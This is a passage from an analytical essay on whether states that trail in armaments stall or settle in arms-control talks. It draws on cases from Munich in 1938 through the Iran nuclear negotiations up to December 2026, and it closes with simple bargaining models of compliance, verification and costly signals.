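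Chamberlain's cabinet paid little attention to this difference. At a meeting on 22 March 1938, a minister unnamed in the minutes agreed that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" His colleagues replied that the air force would have modern aeroplanes in two years. Intelligence reports had been telling the government since the autumn of 1936 that Germany was rearming faster than Britain could. Yet no minister asked the military chiefs how the balance would change if Germany absorbed Czechoslovakia until 16 September, too late for an answer before Munich.

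Pischedda calls this competition neglect, the habit of thinking about one's own future strength while treating the opponent's as fixed. Hitler avoided this error in 1938. When his generals wanted to wait until the army was fully prepared, he answered that Germany's opponents would be prepared by then too.

### Whether Britain was stalling

Britain wanted an agreement and signed one, so it was not stalling in the sense used here. Its motives are still disputed. Grimwood (1996), in *Aftermath of Munich*, thinks Chamberlain mainly wanted to prevent a war, not postpone it, although Chamberlain saw the need to speed up air defence. *When states appease* (2014) explains the policy partly by the electoral reasons Chamberlain's party had to spend money at home. Both accounts are compatible with the possibility that Chamberlain was hedging, hoping the agreement would last while rearming in case it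 did not.

It is also unclear how much time the agreement itself bought. Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia in 1938, not Britain. Britain had no treaty obligation to defend the Czechs, but France did, and ministers feared that a French declaration of war would draw Britain in. If Britain and France had both stayed out, Britain could have rearmed for another year without signing anything, and Germany might have lost men and destroyed Czech weapons in the fighting. If France had fought, Britain would have had to either join a war it thought it was unready for or abandon its main ally, a choice the agreement let it avoid.

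### The Baruch Plan: who disarms first

The Soviet Union had far less to fear from an immediate attack in 1946 than Britain had in 1938. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had fewer than a dozen and little idea where the Soviet plants were. That June Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was looking for ways to keep atomic energy peaceful.

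Under the plan, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of nuclear work, and only it could research atomic explosives. Baruch had added penalties for violations. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the American energy department, he wanted them to be "immediate and certain", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the controls were working.

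The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first. Five days after Baruch spoke, its delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would have to destroy their stocks within three months of ratifying it, according to an American government paper in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control.

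Both plans set out a sequence of steps that required one side to trust the other at the most dangerous point. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up control of its nuclear materials while the United States still had bombs. Washington might then have kept saying indefinitely that the controls were inadequate. A New Zealand parliamentary paper (available from the National Library of New Zealand) records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential". Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own.

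Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked carefully on their negotiating position. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had already warned that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether.

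In 1947 the Soviet Union offered a fuller plan for inspection. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought it was very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet proposals had become more practical, but Stalin had other reasons to improve them. As the Wilson Center points out, criticising the American plan while offering a coherent alternative could deny Washington any political advantage from its atomic monopoly.

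Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a colleague's judgement, not a record of a decision, but it fits what the Soviet programme was doing.

### Whether the talks affected the Soviet bomb

Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The first Soviet reactor began operating on 25 December 1946. Five days later the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

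There is no sign that the talks slowed this work, and it is hard to see how they could have sped it up. The Soviet Union needed uranium, reactors and a plant to separate plutonium, and the talks provided none of these. An outright refusal in June 1946 would probably not have led to an attack. The United States was already keeping its nuclear technology to itself, and it went on making bombs during the negotiations.

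The Soviet programme also moved at close to the pace some Americans had expected without any talks. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research for the American government, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union probably gained no time by negotiating, though it did gain a political side benefit.

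### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The next major negotiation, over nuclear testing, did involve a pause. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests, having just finished a series of its own as the United States was about to begin one. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the political pressure this put on the American government. The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

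On 31 October the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a permanent test ban. The two Western powers stopped testing when the talks began. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first week and then stopped too. Its United Nations ambassador, Valerian Zorin, had said it would keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British tests of that year, according to TIME's *Nuclear Tests Stop*.

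Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer to discuss inspection. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, repeated a theory that Moscow was reluctant to accept a ban because Soviet officials had learned from the meeting that they were "considerably behind". If so, the preparatory talks had made a ban less attractive to the trailing side.

A test ban tends to preserve the leading state's advantage in weapon design, but it may still suit a trailing state if the leading state would otherwise test more often and learn faster. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made this argument to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in July 1961. According to Sakharov's memoirs, Khrushchev had just told a meeting of scientists that testing would resume, and Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would mainly help the United States.

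The negotiators had meanwhile spent almost three years on verification. The Western powers wanted to inspect the sites of earth tremors that might have been underground tests. In August 1960 the United States suggested twenty inspections and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes Soviet reluctance partly to fear that inspectors would discover that the country had exaggerated its nuclear strength. The fear was reasonable, because Khrushchev had boasted of producing missiles in large numbers but in 1961 had only a handful that could reach the United States.

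At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first device on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including one on 30 October that the Americans estimated at fifty megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever made. On 3 September the United States and Britain had proposed an immediate halt. A chronology in ICAAD's archive records that the Soviet delegate replied by reading out his government's earlier statement.

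President John Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. A series of that size needed devices, aircraft and instruments, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it while the diplomats were still meeting. By Sakharov's account, the decision came at least seven weeks before the first test.

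This does not show that the Soviet Union entered the talks in 1958 to gain time. It may have wanted a ban then and changed its mind by 1961. It went 34 months without a test, which is a long time for a weapons programme to work on designs it cannot try out. During those months France began testing, a summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a crisis over Berlin grew.

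The United States had also kept the option of testing. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that it considered itself free to resume, although it would give notice first. According to an official history in ICAAD's archive, American weapons laboratories pressed for new tests, and Kennedy was studying the question when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States exploded a device underground on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first new Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. By preparing in secret, the Soviet Union gained a lead of about eight months in atmospheric testing, but the United States responded with a large series of its own.

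The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections a complete test ban would need. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union had by then completed two years of large atmospheric tests and had less to lose from giving them up.

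### Refusing a freeze and accepting parity

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear missiles and bombers, and of defences against them. Strategic weapons were the long-range weapons with which the United States and the Soviet Union could strike each other directly. The United States then had more than 800 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 200. The United States also led in bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

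The Soviet Union rejected the freeze as inspection without disarmament. Agreeing would have fixed its disadvantage in land-based missiles at about four to one, just as it was preparing to build many new ones. Refusing added little danger, because even 200 missiles could devastate American cities if the United States attacked.

The United States then stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles, a total it reached in 1967, while the Soviet Union continued building. Refusal helped the Soviet Union partly because of this decision. If the United States had kept adding missiles as fast as the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union would have spent more money and still been behind, as Britain was in 1939.

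If the Soviet Union stalled over missiles, it probably did so in 1967 and early 1968. Johnson proposed talks on limiting both missiles and missile defences. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, agreed in principle by March 1967, but Moscow did not say it was ready to begin until June 1968. It added several hundred land-based missiles in those sixteen months. This is consistent with stalling, but Soviet leaders also disagreed with the American view that missile defences were dangerous. Kosygin told Johnson in 1967 that offensive weapons caused the problem.

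The two governments planned to start talks in the autumn of 1968, but Johnson cancelled the meeting after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. President Richard Nixon's administration then spent months reviewing its position, and Moscow took until October 1969 to agree on a date. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, roughly as many as the United States, but was still well behind in bombers and submarine missiles.

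Waiting longer had also become riskier for the Soviet Union. The United States was planning a missile defence system and testing missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union trailed in both technologies and could have fallen behind again. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union more land-based launchers than the United States, about 1,600 to 1,054, but did not limit warheads.

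### When a laggard refuses

One hypothesis is that a trailing state stalls when the leader can hurt it during the delay, and refuses when the leader cannot. This hypothesis fits some of these decisions better than others.

| Decision | What the leader could do meanwhile | Response | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1938 | Bomb British cities, as ministers believed | Settled and rearmed | Poor |
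| Soviet Union, 1946 | Little that would stop the bomb project | Refused, with counter-proposals | Good |
| Soviet Union, 1958–61 | Test more weapons and extend its lead | Stopped testing, negotiated, then resumed | Uncertain |
| Soviet Union, 1964 | Build more missiles, but not attack safely | Refused | Good |
| Soviet Union, 1967–68 | Build missile defences | Agreed to talk, then delayed | Uncertain |
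| Soviet Union, 1969–72 | Deploy defences and multiple warheads | Settled near parity | Poor |

A simpler explanation for the Soviet refusals is the terms on offer. The Baruch Plan would have prevented the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb, and the 1964 freeze would have kept it far behind in missiles. A government might refuse such terms whether or not it felt safe. China's conduct on AI is similarly hard to judge if the limits under discussion would preserve an American lead.

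North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2003 are better tests, because each was in danger and received an offer to stop its programme while it was behind. Both were much weaker than the Soviet Union, and both gave up something that Moscow would not, though North Korea was also promised new reactors. This suggests that a threat makes a trailing state more willing to negotiate and to offer concessions to gain time. But Britain and North Korea both signed agreements under threat, so these cases do not show that a threatened state will stall.

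Whether a trailing state settles seems to depend on what it expects to happen if it waits. In 1964 the Soviet Union could expect to narrow the missile gap, but by 1969 another few years might have widened it again. Such expectations can be wrong, and Chamberlain's government made concessions at Munich without working out whether Germany would gain more than Britain from the delay.

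## Limits, deadlines and attacks during talks: Iran, 2013 to 2026

Hassan Rouhani, Iran's negotiator during the suspensions of 2003 to 2005, became its president in August 2013. By then Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to almost 20 per cent. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China wanted Iran to stop advancing its programme before the main negotiations began. Over the next thirteen years, Iran's opponents used a freeze, automatic penalties, deadlines and finally bombing to try to keep it from gaining by delay. Iran cut back its enrichment under the freeze and the agreement that followed, but advanced it during later talks that had no freeze.

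### A freeze before the main talks

Under the Joint Plan of Action, the interim agreement of 24 November 2013, Iran promised to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent and to eliminate its stock of 20 per cent gas, diluting half and turning the rest into oxide. It also promised not to install more centrifuges or start up the heavy-water reactor at Arak. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, every day.

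In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue over six months and a promise of no new nuclear sanctions. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, which gave Iran a reason to want a final deal. The six governments also accepted that a final deal would allow some enrichment, which the Europeans had refused in 2005.

The freeze began on 20 January 2014. In the weeks around the signing, Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent had grown from 196 to 209 kilograms, but by July Iran had diluted or converted all of it, giving up its material closest to bomb grade. The negotiators missed three deadlines before they reached a final agreement on 14 July 2015. Iran still gained something from the delay, because the extensions gave it about $700 million a month from its frozen accounts and it went on enriching to 5 per cent and testing better centrifuges.

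Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the interim agreement a historic mistake because it eased sanctions and left Iran's nuclear plants standing. The danger was real, because a freeze can become permanent by default while the trailing state collects payments for work it has only paused. In this case, stricter limits replaced the freeze in January 2016, two years after it began.

### The 2015 limits

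| | Before the talks | Limit in the 2015 deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Almost 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes | 300 kg of gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Fordow | Enriching to almost 20 per cent | No enrichment | 15 years |
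| Breakout time, by American estimates | 2 to 3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

The one-year figure follows from a rough calculation. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing a bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium, about 28 kilograms, takes roughly 5,400 units from natural uranium. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, did about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed fourteen months. Starting with the 300 kilograms of gas that Iran could keep would have cut that to about twelve months.

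Iran had to carry out its main steps before the sanctions ended, so any delay would have postponed its own sanctions relief. It shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed some 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. It finished in January 2016, three months after the deal formally took effect.

The deal also provided for "snapback", which could restore United Nations sanctions without a new majority. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had thirty days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Snapback would expire on 18 October 2025.

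Critics objected that most of the limits would expire. Iran could keep its engineers employed, wait ten or fifteen years and then expand its programme legally. This is a fair description of hedging. But an agreement that for a decade keeps the trailing state a year away from having enough material for a bomb also gives the leading state time, including time to negotiate a longer one.

### What Iran did after the American withdrawal

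President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. IAEA inspectors had found Iran within the nuclear limits, apart from two small overruns on heavy water. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was about 124 kilograms that month, well below the limit.

Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for almost fourteen months more, while the Europeans tried and failed to restore the trade it had lost. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on its enrichment level. It then stopped observing other limits one at a time, announcing each step. This left it room to reverse course and gave its opponents no single moment that seemed to justify an attack. After the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November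 2020, parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

| Date of the IAEA figures | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018, American withdrawal | 124 kg | None |
| February 2021, before talks with the Biden administration | 2,968 kg | None |
| November 2021, talks about to resume | 2,490 kg | 18 kg |
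| February 2022, draft nearly complete | 3,197 kg | 33 kg |
| August 2022, talks failing | 3,941 kg | 56 kg |
| February 2025, before talks with the second Trump administration | 8,294 kg | 275 kg |
| 13 June 2025, Israeli attack | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had nearly all the necessary work done on it. Turning about 50 kilograms of it into enough 90 per cent uranium for one bomb takes only about 60 units of enrichment work, which some 830 IR-1 centrifuges, once set up, could do in a month. Iran therefore no longer needed a large plant that inspectors or bombers could easily find.

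### The talks of 2021 and 2022

Talks on restoring the 2015 deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran would not meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried proposals between them. The talks stopped in June after Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, won Iran's presidential election, and resumed only at the end of November. By March 2022 the text was nearly complete, but Russia then demanded guarantees for its trade with Iran. Iran and the United States also disagreed about the US designation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist group and an IAEA inquiry into undeclared sites. The Europeans circulated what they called a final text in August. Iran replied, but the talks lapsed that autumn.

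The Washington Institute's *Countering Iran's Deceptive Behavior in Nuclear Negotiations* describes Iran's conduct as systematic stalling. By its account, Iran refused to start talks, then dragged them out over procedure, then took months to reject a draft it had accepted in principle. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent tripled between November and August, which fits that account.

But Iran also had a reason to hesitate over the text. It wanted a guarantee that the next American president would not leave the deal again, and Joe Biden could not bind his successor. The commitment problem now lay with the leading state. Iran would have had to export uranium and take apart centrifuges for sanctions relief that might last only until January 2025. Trump did return to office that month, so the fear was reasonable.

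It is also doubtful that the talks were the programme's main protection. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by about 4 kilograms a month between November 2021 and August 2022. Over the next two and a half years, with no serious negotiation on the deal, it grew by more than 7 kilograms a month on average, yet nobody bombed the enrichment plants or restored the UN sanctions. If the talks had been the main protection, that pressure would probably have come soon after they failed.

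### Sixty days in 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, proposing negotiations with a two-month deadline and threatening military action if they failed. Khamenei reportedly agreed to talks after advisers warned him that war and the economic crisis could bring down the government. American and Iranian envoys began indirect talks in Oman on 12 April.

This time Iran had not frozen anything. It had sharply increased its output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent the previous December, and from February to June the stock grew by about 40 kilograms a month, almost enough each time for another bomb. According to an Iranian news outlet, Tehran offered to lower enrichment to 3.67 per cent for a time in exchange for frozen funds and oil sales, and later to give up high enrichment permanently and accept wider inspections. The United States moved towards demanding that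 Iran end enrichment altogether. Iran's offer was more than a request for time, but the two governments disagreed over whether Iran could enrich at all, the same issue on which the European talks had failed in 2005.

The Washington Institute predicted that Iran would try to undermine the two-month deadline. A firm deadline can force a stalling state to choose, but it also requires the leading state to judge whether slow progress reflects bad faith or a hard problem. Two months was very short for nuclear talks, since the 2015 deal had taken eighteen months even with a freeze in place.

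On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before a sixth round of talks, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except possibly a new one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about that plant only that month. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

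The attack ended the inspections that had allowed outsiders to count the uranium. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure at the end of August, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its stock and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could restart, but the Europeans thought this was not enough, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void in a letter dated 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian-language page, reproduces the agency's later report, which gives the letter's date.

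Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China could not stop it. But the Europeans had to either use it or let it expire, and once they had used it, they had little left to threaten Iran with.

### Geneva, the war and the Islamabad memorandum

American and Iranian negotiators resumed talks on 6 February 2026 and met in Geneva that month, while the United States assembled forces in the region. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time in less than nine months, again during negotiations, and killed Khamenei. The talks may have given the United States, the leading state, time to move its forces into place. As with Britain's fleet in 1982, though, the deployment would have taken those weeks anyway.

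Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed, and fired on American bases and Gulf states. A ceasefire began on 7 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. Both presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, though Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) dates the signing to 18 June.

The memorandum gave the two governments sixty days, which they could extend if both agreed, to reach a final deal, according to ECNS's *Read the full text of the 14-point MoU between U.S. and Iran* (2026). Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would add no sanctions or forces. In International Business Times Australia's *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran*, an American official compared the arrangement to a dial with which Washington would increase economic relief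 as Iran's behaviour improved. The Iranian version, translated in Sio's *FACTBOX* (2026), committed Iran at least to diluting its enriched stock on site under IAEA supervision, by a method and timetable still to be agreed.

This looked like the 2013 freeze but lacked two of its safeguards. In 2014 Iran began removing its most dangerous material at once, whereas in 2026 it could keep that material until a final deal. Inspectors checked the earlier freeze every day, but now they had no access to the bombed sites. After the first talks on the memorandum, Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return. Iran's foreign ministry answered that it would deal with the agency under its existing safeguards and domestic laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Those laws included the July 2025 suspension.

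The truce broke down over shipping before anyone could test Iran's nuclear promises. The memorandum required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, which ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) identifies as a weakness. On 26 June the United States struck Iran after accusing it of a drone attack on a merchant ship. On 7 July, after strikes on three more ships, the United States bombed dozens of targets and restored its sanctions on Iranian oil, according to WTOP News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026). Iran stopped carrying out the memorandum on 18 July, and the sixty days ran out on 17 August.

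### The position in December 2026

Iran now says the United States must act first, and has set seven conditions, including an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, compensation and the release of its frozen money. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, declared on 4 December that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met all of them, according to *المسار الدبلوماسي يراوح مكانه..إيران تصعد*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Diplomats and officials told Reuters that Iran was offering to reopen the strait first and discuss its nuclear programme later. Washington wants verifiable nuclear commitments from the start, according to Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

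Trump has stopped asking for a deal. On 1 December he said, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form", according to International Business Times UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Qatar says it is still passing messages between the two sides. A new attack is also possible. CBS News reported on 20 November that the United States and Israel were considering one, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

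Waiting has so far brought Iran less than some expected. When Vance proposed direct talks in a letter, Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, replied on 31 October that he saw no need for a meeting yet. Iran held out past the American midterm elections of 3 November, as Musgrave had predicted. The Republicans lost the Senate, but Trump then took Vance off the negotiations instead of improving the offer. Iran's consumer prices in October were almost 89 per cent higher than a year earlier. Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, told Reuters that Iran would eventually escalate if the blockade continued, because "they can't last".

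The leader is also waiting, without knowing what Iran is doing in the meantime. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent were, or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency believes Iran was storing the material in tunnels at Isfahan and has noted regular traffic at the entrance. Western officials told Reuters that much of it was probably under Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. Both could be right if Iran has moved or divided the stock. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

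### Two readings of thirteen years

Those who believe Iran stalled throughout cite its negotiating habits as much as its stockpile. The Washington Institute lists concessions shortly before IAEA votes, insistence on intermediaries, and attempts to divide the governments opposing it. Trump was blunter in November, when, according to JNS, he said the Iranians had been "bullshitting people for 51 years". On this view, even the 2015 agreement was a pause, and Iran kept the knowledge and machines it needed to enrich uranium to 60 per cent soon after the limits lapsed.

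The other reading is that Iran kept to its limits while it was getting something in return. It accepted a deal, gave up most of its enriched uranium before it received the deal's benefits, and stayed within the enrichment limits for more than a year after the United States withdrew. It was then attacked twice during talks. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* quotes an interview in which Araghchi has since asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it and the war resumed two months later.

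Iran was probably not stalling throughout the period from 2013 to 2019. A state that only wanted time would have kept extending the interim agreement, which already provided sanctions relief, rather than send its stock of enriched uranium to Russia. The evidence fits hedging better, because Iran also kept its engineers and tested new centrifuges. The case for stalling is stronger in 2021 and 2022, though the American refusal to guarantee the deal also explains much of Iran's behaviour in those years. The 2025 talks lasted only two months, too short a time to show whether Iran would have accepted a tolerable offer.

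Araghchi's complaint is also incomplete. The United States accused Iran of attacking ships before it struck Iran in June and July, and Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had helped prompt the attack of 2025. Iran could have frozen production that April without much harm to its long-term position, but a freeze would not have reassured its leaders about the next American president.

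### What the next laggard may conclude

A laggard now has to estimate two risks before it accepts limits. The leader may abandon the agreement later, as in 2018, or attack before there is one, as in 2025 and 2026. The worked example from bargaining theory shows how these risks change the laggard's choice. In that example, the laggard gets 0.4 from the existing division, 0.3 from a war, and 0.9 if it finishes its programme in secret (0.2 in the first period and 0.7 in the second). Let q be the chance that the leader keeps its side and s the chance that a secret programme succeeds, and suppose that war follows if the leader doesn't keep its side or the secret programme fails.

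An agreement is then worth 0.3 + 0.1q to the laggard, and a secret programme is worth 0.3 + 0.6s. The secret programme is better when s is greater than q/6. A laggard that fully trusts the leader needs a better than one-in-six chance of success to prefer secrecy. If it thinks the leader is only 50% likely to keep its word, the threshold falls to one in twelve.

Inspections can lower the threshold further. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and both attacks followed IAEA findings. If information from inspections would help an attacker enough to reduce the laggard's payoff from war after a broken agreement to 0.2, an agreement with an even chance of holding is worth 0.3 to the laggard, which it could expect from a secret programme even if it were certain to be caught. It might still admit inspectors, but it would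 want to be paid first or to keep part of its stock beyond their reach. Iran is now demanding payment first and may be keeping some of its stock from inspectors. One European official told Reuters that Iran had "every incentive" to pursue a secret programme that would deter another attack.

Governments may also have drawn the opposite lesson from the attacks, which showed how exposed a laggard is when it has most of the material for a bomb but no bomb, and how well Israeli and American intelligence could find Iran's leaders. A government that expects to be discovered has a lower s and may prefer to settle early, before its programme looks worth bombing. This holds only if settling early is safer than continuing. Nobody openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the 2015 deal was in force, which suggests that it is safer, but the United States withdrew from the deal while Iran was keeping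 it, which is strong evidence against.

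## Telling a stalling offer from a sincere one, and making delay costly

Iran's experience gives the next trailing state reasons to settle early and reasons to work in secret. The leading state can influence that choice through the terms it offers and the pressure it applies during talks. It also has to judge, usually from little evidence, whether the trailing state wants an agreement at all.

### What keeps a laggard to an agreement

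A laggard that stops its programme under an agreement collects whatever reward the leader has promised and saves the cost of further building. If it cheats, it may finish the programme, but the leader may find out and punish it. It therefore complies if

reward + building cost saved + (chance of detection × punishment) ≥ gain from finishing

In a hypothetical case, finishing its programme would be worth 0.5 to the laggard. The leader offers a reward of 0.1, stopping saves the laggard 0.2, and punishment for cheating would take away 0.4. The reward and the saving total 0.3, so the expected punishment has to make up the other 0.2. The laggard therefore complies only if it thinks the leader has at least an even chance of catching it.

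A bigger reward can replace inspections. With a reward of 0.3, this laggard would comply even if nobody checked. But the leader will not offer more than the agreement is worth to it, and a generous reward may encourage other states to start programmes.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A cheating laggard keeps the reward until the leader catches it | 0.60 |
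| The programme is nearly finished, so stopping saves only 0.05 | about 0.88 |
| The leader punishes only half the violations it finds | 1.00 |
| The leader finds out early enough to stop the programme | about 0.22 |

The original figure assumes that a cheating laggard does not receive the reward. This is realistic if the leader pays for something a cheat would not hand over, such as its centrifuges. If the leader pays in monthly instalments, an undetected cheat receives them too.

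The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A laggard that believes this may cheat even if it expects to be caught. But American governments have not always been so patient, as their response to North Korea in 2002 showed.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a similar condition from a model in which the laggard can cheat in any period. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work completes the weapon, τ the chance that the leader detects work that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of the work. S is everything the two sides save by having an agreement, and so the most the leader could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the laggard would be with the weapon than after a failed attempt and punishment. With δ again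 standing for the weight a state gives to the next period, an agreement that relies on the leader's own intelligence can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the laggard can expect to lose, either because the weapon appears or because the leader detects the work first. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.02. If the laggard has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the leader needs about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the work. If a more skilled laggard has a 20 per cent chance and nothing else changes, the leader needs about a 47 per cent chance of detection.

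Coe and Vaynman therefore expect technically advanced states to need closer monitoring. They also expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a state's first secret bomb changes the balance of power more than its hundred-and-first.

### Steps a stalling government would avoid

Before a laggard signs anything, the leader has to judge it mainly by its offers, and a stalling government can copy any offer that gives up little. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studies how costly signals can build trust between states that mistrust each other. He finds that a trustworthy state can reassure the other side if it is willing to take greater risks for cooperation than an untrustworthy state would.

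Suppose a settlement would be worth 0.3 to a sincere laggard, and a few more months of talks would be worth 0.1 to a stalling one. Both would give up something they value at 0.05, so the leader would learn nothing from that concession. Neither would give up 0.4. Only the sincere laggard would give up 0.2, so the leader could use a concession of that size to tell the two apart.

In practice the leader does not know these values and can only adjust its estimate. It might start by giving a laggard a 50 per cent chance of being sincere, and expect every sincere laggard but only a quarter of stalling ones to take a certain step. If the laggard takes the step, that chance rises to 80 per cent. The leader in the earlier bargaining example needed that much confidence before it would talk instead of attacking. Refusal is weaker evidence of stalling if some sincere laggards would also refuse. If 60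 per cent of sincere laggards and no stalling ones would take a step, a refusal lowers the chance of sincerity from 50 to about 29 per cent.

Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, without waiting for a treaty. A government that wanted better relations could do without those troops more easily than one that meant to attack Western Europe.

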